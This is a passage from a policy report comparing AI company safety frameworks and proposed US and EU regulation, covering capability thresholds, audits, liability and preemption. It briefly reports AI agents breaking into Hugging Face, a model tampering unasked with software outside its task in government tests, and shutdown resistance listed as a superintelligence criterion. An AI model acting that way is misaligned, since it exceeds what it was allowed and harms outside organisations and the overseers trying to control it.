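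Chinese developers are able to write a framework. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops models, published one in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

### OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

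On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days later, other customers began to receive a version that refuses advanced requests.

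No law set a limit on how well a model may hack, because SB 53 and the EU AI Act largely leave such limits to the developer. Only OpenAI's own framework tied a specific level of hacking ability to particular restrictions.

The framework probably wasn't the only reason OpenAI showed restraint. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it was under pressure from prosecutors and the press. OpenAI also rated its own model and judged its own safeguards.

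The restrictions also have to work. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model tampered, unasked, with software outside its task that other organisations depend on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These results don't show how Astra behaves with the classifiers on, but they suggest that preventing such tampering depends heavily on them.

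The framework also did not prevent the July attack, which came from models still being tested. That month, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the promise to stop regardless of what its competitors did.

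Anthropic reasoned that a developer that pauses alone can't make the world safe. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would do little to prevent a biological weapon if three others sold equally capable models with weaker safeguards. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, each keeps developing models because the others might, and nobody finds out whether the others would have paused if the leading company had.

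The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its current ones, and that it will advise policymakers. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations are what it would take to keep catastrophic risks low, so by its own reasoning its firm promises may not be enough.

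Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead over its competitors but can't make a strong case that the model is safe. In the other, all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation includes a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners on safety. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

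Much therefore depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI has automated research. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't meet the second test if other factors keep the overall pace of progress the same.

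That definition is a defensible way to detect runaway progress, but it also determines when outside experts must review a heavily redacted risk report. By changing it, Anthropic can change when it has to delay a model and when it has to get outside review. The board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He does credit the company with announcing the change openly and in advance. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

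Anthropic has carried out parts of that plan. In August, it published a *Risk Report* (2026) that covers several risks, including how models might sabotage the company's work. In February, it had also set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that such goals are not hard commitments.

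On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the view that the February change made a pause impossible. However, the pause doesn't by itself stop the company from training such models or using them internally, and the old pledge covered training. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes.

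The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version it published in August, according to Stelling and colleagues.

### How outsiders rate the companies

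Three recent assessments allow a rough comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data comes from or how often they enforce their acceptable use policies. Each adequate answer earns one point. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on their broader conduct, using public documents and a survey of the companies.

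| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Framework study, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No framework | F |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | No framework | F |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | F |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect changes in method, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM's score of 95 shows that an AI company can disclose far more than the average, though IBM sells mainly to other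 companies, which may demand more information than the public does.

The highest-scoring company framework in Stelling and colleagues' study received 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers set a standard that no AI company currently meets, so a low score doesn't mean that a framework is worthless. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the best practices and the median was widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, although other companies could appoint one without any new science.

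The study scores companies on what they promise, so a careful company that writes little scores badly, and a company can score well even if it breaks its detailed promises. Its result for Anthropic also predates the February rewrite. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

No company got an overall grade better than C+ in the AI Safety Index, and every company got a D+ or worse for its preparations against the most extreme risks. OpenAI fell to a C from a C+ in the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December.

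These grades depend heavily on the panel, since each expert could decide how to weigh the evidence. The Future of Life Institute and some of the panel's members campaign for stricter AI rules, and a different panel might have graded more generously. The ranking is more reliable than the grades, because Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second in the framework study. Meta and Google DeepMind swapped places in that study, probably because it covered only their written commitments, not their research.

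### Company practice and the EU's Code

If companies already do most of what the Code of Practice requires, complying with it should take little extra work. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each measure in the safety chapter of the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

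This undermines the claim that the Code's measures are untried in the industry. It doesn't show that the companies would comply, and the researchers don't claim it does. One company may have run an outside test once, while the Code would require such tests for every new model. Companies can also use similar words for different practices. Saeri and colleagues found that the documents they compared used "red teaming" for different methods, carried out by different people.

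Companies that signed the Code have so far scored only slightly higher on the transparency index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The index appeared only months after the Code, so the difference may exist because more open companies were more willing to sign.

### Models for law or substitutes for it

Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws", according to a company statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. This has largely happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks after Anthropic did, and California and New York then made such frameworks a legal requirement. Legislators could require them with some confidence because several companies had already written them.

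On a less favourable reading, company policies let governments put off making their own rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have built a lasting alternative. Legislators who believe companies will pause when necessary have less reason to require it, and may find out too late that the companies have withdrawn the promise.

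It is hard to prove that voluntary policies have delayed legislation. California, New York and the EU all passed laws while these policies were in force, and the federal government's opposition to state AI laws has more obvious causes, such as competition with China. Companies' retreat from pledges to pause is better evidence that the policies are poor substitutes for law than that they have delayed it.

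Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge also supports this. If a company can't reasonably stop because its competitors will continue, it needs a rule that applies to all of them. Developers can help write such a rule, but they can't impose it on each other. Anthropic accepts the need for a common rule in its policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough.

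Laws have already made parts of company practice compulsory, such as publishing and following a safety framework in California and testing the most capable models in the EU. Most providers in the EU must also include their acceptable use policies in the documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. But as Klyman notes, the AI Act doesn't require them to enforce those policies. By contrast, China's Interim Measures require providers to act against people who use their services illegally, for example by warning them or suspending their accounts.

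A legal duty to follow a published framework doesn't necessarily make a company's most ambitious promises enforceable. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's requirements in separate documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues consider less comprehensive than the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. California could therefore have difficulty fining the company for breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy. None of these laws specifies a capability at which a developer must stop training a model, so they don't replace the pledge that Anthropic withdrew.

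## What wider regulation would require

Since 2025, legislators and AI companies have proposed most of the powers that would close these gaps. Illinois has enacted one, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models. But the proposals mostly concern catastrophes involving the largest companies' models, so they would do little for people who lose work to AI or live beside a data centre. Nearly all the proposals are American. In 2026, the EU postponed some duties and began to enforce others.

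### Four American proposals

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would divide developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to follow a published safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and be audited every year. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to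 assess it continuously.

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. The bill would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Under the other two proposals, the government would evaluate models. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The older Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy do the testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not sell a system until the system met the programme's safety criteria.

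| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary, by a temporary emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, if the developer doesn't carry out the NSA's recommendations |
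| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy, with help from third parties | The government, by withholding permission to sell |

### Adding risks without a new statute

Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. If AI agents damaged the systems of a thousand companies in separate incidents, costing each company $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would reach the definition's $1 billion minimum. The Act gives Commerce officials narrow powers to make rules, for instance on what a safety framework must contain, but only Congress could change the definition.

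Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list if they fall within the eight areas the list already covers and are at least as dangerous as the uses already on it. It could probably add AI tutors, because education is one of the areas, but not AI companions, which don't fit any of them.

American drug law offers a faster model. When chemists alter a molecule to escape a ban and the new substance is an imminent hazard to public safety, the attorney general can place it under the strictest controls for two years and extend them for one more. Congress could similarly let an official add an AI risk to those a law covers. The addition would expire unless Congress confirmed it. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so Congress would have to grant this power in plain terms.

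Such a power would suit specific harms, like pricing agents learning to keep prices high. It would be a poor way to deal with concentration of power, because how large a company may become is a political question that an official shouldn't settle by adding an item to a list.

### Triggers beyond compute

A spending test catches companies that a revenue test misses only if meeting either test is enough. Suppose a new laboratory spends $2 billion on AI research in a year and sells nothing. It would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic's policy framework, on which its bill is based, would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million *or* its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Under this framework, the same laboratory would have the full set of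 duties.

Both proposals still use model size to decide which models to cover, so neither would cover a small model that is as capable as much larger ones. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which would keep ordinary models exempt as computing gets cheaper. It would not let them lower the thresholds when training becomes more efficient.

Some legislators want to define models by what they can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to access secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*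 (2026). OpenAI's agents arguably showed the first of these abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, and few people would call them superintelligent. Any single ability on such a list may appear in ordinary products long before the danger the legislature had in mind.

A more modest change would require developers to notify the regulator when their own tests show a dangerous capability, whatever the model's size. That would help the European Commission, which can already designate a model below its compute threshold but has to learn of it first. However, developers could avoid the duty by not testing.

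### Duties before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a framework under which developers may give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days and that the final text expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

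The American AI Security Act would make such a review compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would prevent the government from blocking a product by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

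The review would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The FRONTIER Act covers such models. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

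In the Hugging Face case, the reporting duty would probably have mattered more than the emergency power. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so to use the emergency power the secretary would have had to show that something much worse was imminent. But the Act counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the Act's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report. OpenAI would therefore have had strong reason to report when its staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

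A stricter approach would require the developer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to show that the model was safe, rather than the regulator having to prove it was dangerous. Britain introduced this duty for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

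Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer in a hurry to release a model would be tempted to make the same assumption, so somebody outside the company would have to check its safety case for flaws.

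### Standards that developers do not set themselves

In some industries, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. American and European aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. An aircraft manufacturer can't set itself a higher limit and publish its reasons, as an AI developer can under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would move some way towards a common standard. Officials would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Verifiers would then judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh" it. This benchmark is weaker than it sounds, because a company that expects its model to speed up the search for cancer drugs could accept a considerable chance of disaster and still claim that the benefits were greater. The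 risk may also fall on people who would not share in the benefits.

Regulators cannot yet set a numerical limit, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of failures that aviation regulators can draw on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Those methods should be developed before the law imposes duties that require them.

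Legislators could begin with rules for testing models. A regulator could require that outsiders test every covered model for a fixed number of hours, that they also receive a version without safeguards, and that the developer hand over all results, including unfavorable ones. These rules would make different companies' results comparable, which a regulator needs before it can set a sensible limit on how dangerous a model may be. Even writing these rules would strain the FRONTIER Act's timetable, since the EU took more than nine months to draft its Code of Practice, which leaves the limits to developers.

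Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours legally enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that her framework also includes independent audits before release. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the bill would postpone the choice of a permanent system, giving the Department of Energy 360 days to recommend one to Congress. That system could include certification, licensing or a new agency. MIRI campaigns against the development of superintelligence and welcomes the bill.

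### Who would verify, and who would pay

Governments could employ their own testers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. For example, testing whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons may involve information that few private evaluators are allowed to see.

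The federal government's main body for testing AI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the center's capacity and independence.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends this choice by arguing that adequate tests still have to be invented. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A law requiring the largest developers to hire verifiers would create steady demand, which might attract money and talent.

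It would also make verifiers dependent on the companies they judge, because a verifier that finds too many problems may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor. Audit firms had this problem, and after Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board to inspect them and funded it with a levy on listed companies. AI regulators could assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers directly from a levy. If a company spent $10 billion on development over three years, a 0.1% levy would raise $10 million, enough to employ about ten specialists for those three years at $330,000 a year each. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on licences and an annual report by Congress's audit office on whether the verifiers remain independent.

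Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access, would see more than auditors who visit once a year. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to cover a single week. An embedded team might have seen the warnings in May and June as they appeared. It would still need the right to choose which records to read. Its members may also adopt the outlook of the company's engineers after working beside them for years.

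Giving outside testers access is of limited use if their findings have no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. For lesser problems, the Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored its own framework for a month could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

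### Liability, which needs no list of risks

A court can order a company to pay for harm that no legislator foresaw. If a chatbot persuades a diabetic man to stop taking insulin, his family can sue even if no AI law mentions insulin. The prospect of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

The EU has made such claims easier. Member states must write its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The directive counts software as a product, so a person injured by defective software does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A model's developer can also be liable if the model was the faulty component in another company's product. If the case is technically very complex, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that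 the claimant has shown to be likely. It can also presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or has broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where no such rule exists, claimants cannot use that last presumption, which weakens their cases.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use purely for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it. The directive also doesn't apply to free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds the software into a product is liable for the result. A developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers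 may be tempted to use this defence because even they don't fully understand their models.

A second EU law would have covered more kinds of harm. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims under national law. A woman who suspected that a program had rejected her job application because of her sex could have asked a court to order the company to disclose evidence about the program. If she showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach affected the program's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so in October. She can still sue, but she has to obtain the evidence under her own country's rules.

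In the United States, claimants rely mostly on state tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm. To prove negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under product liability, they can argue that the design was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the developer of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties later settled, so no higher court decided whether a chatbot is a product.

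Agents that act on their own also pose a difficulty, because many wrongs depend on somebody's intent. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make a developer liable when its system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. Under the draft, Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Crowell & Moring describe a similar bill on AI agents from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy.

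Lawsuits can only partly replace regulation. They usually come after the damage, and a company that has caused a pandemic can't pay for it, so liability can threaten the company with bankruptcy at most. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would struggle to price an event that has never happened. Liability is even less useful when no one can identify who caused the harm. A translator whose income has halved can't show which model was responsible, and no court would treat competition from a better product as a legal wrong.

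### Would new duties cost careful companies nothing?

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* finds that developers ban many uses that governments don't mention, and suggests that governments could therefore add requirements without burdening some developers. The argument's premises are that a company's policy already forbids a use, that a company that forbids a use already does what is needed to prevent it, and that the law would require nothing more.

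The first premise is often true, but the second does not follow from it. For example, Anthropic's policy covered advice in heavily regulated industries, but its Claude 3 models refused few such requests in the same researchers' benchmark. The researchers write that coverage "does not indicate the direct efforts of each company" to reduce a risk. A law requiring the models to withhold this advice would have meant new training and tests, and would probably have annoyed some customers.

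The third premise also fails for a company that does prevent the use. A legal duty would require it to prove this by keeping test records, answering questions from officials and perhaps paying an auditor. It could be fined for a mistake that once led only to an apology. It would also lose the freedom to change its mind, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

A company that already tests its models thoroughly and keeps good records would spend less to meet a new duty than a careless competitor would, and it may even gain from a rule that makes the competitor catch up. But a duty that added no costs for any company would change nothing, because the benefit comes from tests that some companies would otherwise skip.

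### The case against wider rules

Fraud, hacking and discrimination are already illegal whatever tool someone uses, but few existing laws require a developer to check in advance what its model can do. The officials who supervise banks and hospitals know those businesses better than an AI office would, and a new layer of rules may mostly produce paperwork and disputes over who is in charge. These are good reasons not to write AI versions of laws that work.

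Compliance costs burden small companies most. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 would require another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or between 5% and 9% of the price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's supporting study, replied that the think tank had misread their figures. These estimates concern products rather than frontier models. The FRONTIER Act addresses the burden on smaller frontier developers through its tiers. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer at the bottom of the large tier would pay $15 million over three years, or 1.5% of its development spending.

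Tiers help open-weight developers less. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, would require the companies it covers to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. No developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a strict reading could amount to a ban on releasing a covered model's parameters. Legislators could instead limit the duty to systems the company runs itself, and require a careful assessment before a model's parameters are published. Large companies' support for regulation is another reason to be suspicious of it. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Bogen and her co-authors have warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

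Rules written too early may also write the wrong measures into law. Legislators chose training compute when it was the best available sign of a model's abilities, but it became a worse one within a few years. A statute may take a decade to correct, and a strict limit based on an immature test could do harm for years. Expiry dates and yearly reviews reduce this danger. Some duties, such as reporting incidents and registering developers, would be useful even if today's measures turn out to be poor, because they would provide the information needed to write better rules.

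The free-speech objection is strongest against rules on content. A government that can require a model to avoid "harmful" answers can decide that criticism of the government is harmful, as China's standard does with "core socialist values". American courts have been wary of far milder laws. In 2024, a federal judge blocked a California law on deceptive election deepfakes because it also covered parody and satire. The same year, an appeals court stopped California from making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A law that turned the AIR 2024 categories into reporting duties could also be blocked. Legislators can avoid most of the problem by regulating what a model can help someone do, such as break into a power station, rather than the opinions it expresses, although the two are hard to separate completely because instructions for a weapon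 are also speech.

Finally, strict rules in one country may help its rivals. If American developers wait for approval and Chinese developers don't, the most capable models may eventually come from companies that American law can't reach. A 60-day review would have taken more than half the time between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But companies already have their best models for about two months, on average, before the public gets anything comparable, so a review that ran alongside their own tests might add little delay. Rules on market access also apply to foreign companies that sell in the country. However, they don't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, and domestic regulation has no good way to address that risk.

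### Who may regulate AI in the United States

Congress can override a state law or authorise a federal agency to do so, and a court can strike one down. A president can't repeal one, so Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 works indirectly, through lawsuits against state AI laws and the threat of withholding some broadband funding.

The White House can also pressure state legislators. In February 2026, it told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill similar to SB 53, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

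AI companies want national rules, partly because filing one set of forms costs less than filing fifty. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Obernolte and Trahan, who also argue for a single framework, released a broader draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. The three-year freeze also drew written opposition from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

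The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to state rules on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States would keep their laws on children, consumers and the use of AI by employers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

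The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats from January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking her bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. According to National Law Review, Congress is now far less likely to block state laws altogether.

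Passing anything else will be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without slowing innovation. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence budget. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the administration keeps its existing tools, including the task force against state laws.

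Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Democratic leaders of House committees have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request, but from January these leaders will be able to issue subpoenas.

The EU has moved in the opposite direction on part of its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus postponed the strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly while the technical standards were unfinished. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, so the EU can now question a model's developer about systemic risk, but a bank that uses the model to reject loan applicants will not face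 the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027.

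## What policy comparison can contribute to international cooperation

National laws can't deal with every AI risk, because people can download models that foreign companies have published, and an agent running in one country can break into a server in another. Comparing governments' and companies' documents can help diplomats find topics on which countries could cooperate. It is much less useful for predicting whether a government will accept a binding duty.

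### From shared wording to cooperation

Comparing policies can help governments find topics for cooperation, starting with risks that several governments and their companies all name. There may be no known way to test a model for a risk that only governments name, and foreign ministries may see no reason to negotiate about a risk that only companies name.

Negotiators have to check that they mean the same thing by the same words, because two delegations could promise to reduce "systemic risk" while thinking of almost entirely different risks. In the EU AI Act, the term covers dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks. In the first International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, systemic risks include job losses, market concentration and environmental damage.

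The form of cooperation should fit how much the governments agree. If they define a problem in the same way and test for it in similar ways, they can write a common technical standard or accept each other's test results. If they fear the same danger but test for it differently, they can compare their tests before promising anything. If they use the same word but don't agree on its meaning, officials or scholars should first explain what they mean by it. A treaty at that stage would probably be too vague to change what anyone does.

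### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of whether American and Chinese texts mean the same thing. Researchers fluent in both languages compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, reading each in the original. The documents include regulations, executive orders, technical standards, company white papers, the reports that developers publish with new models, and two Chinese draft AI laws written by scholars, which have no legal force. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own audience.

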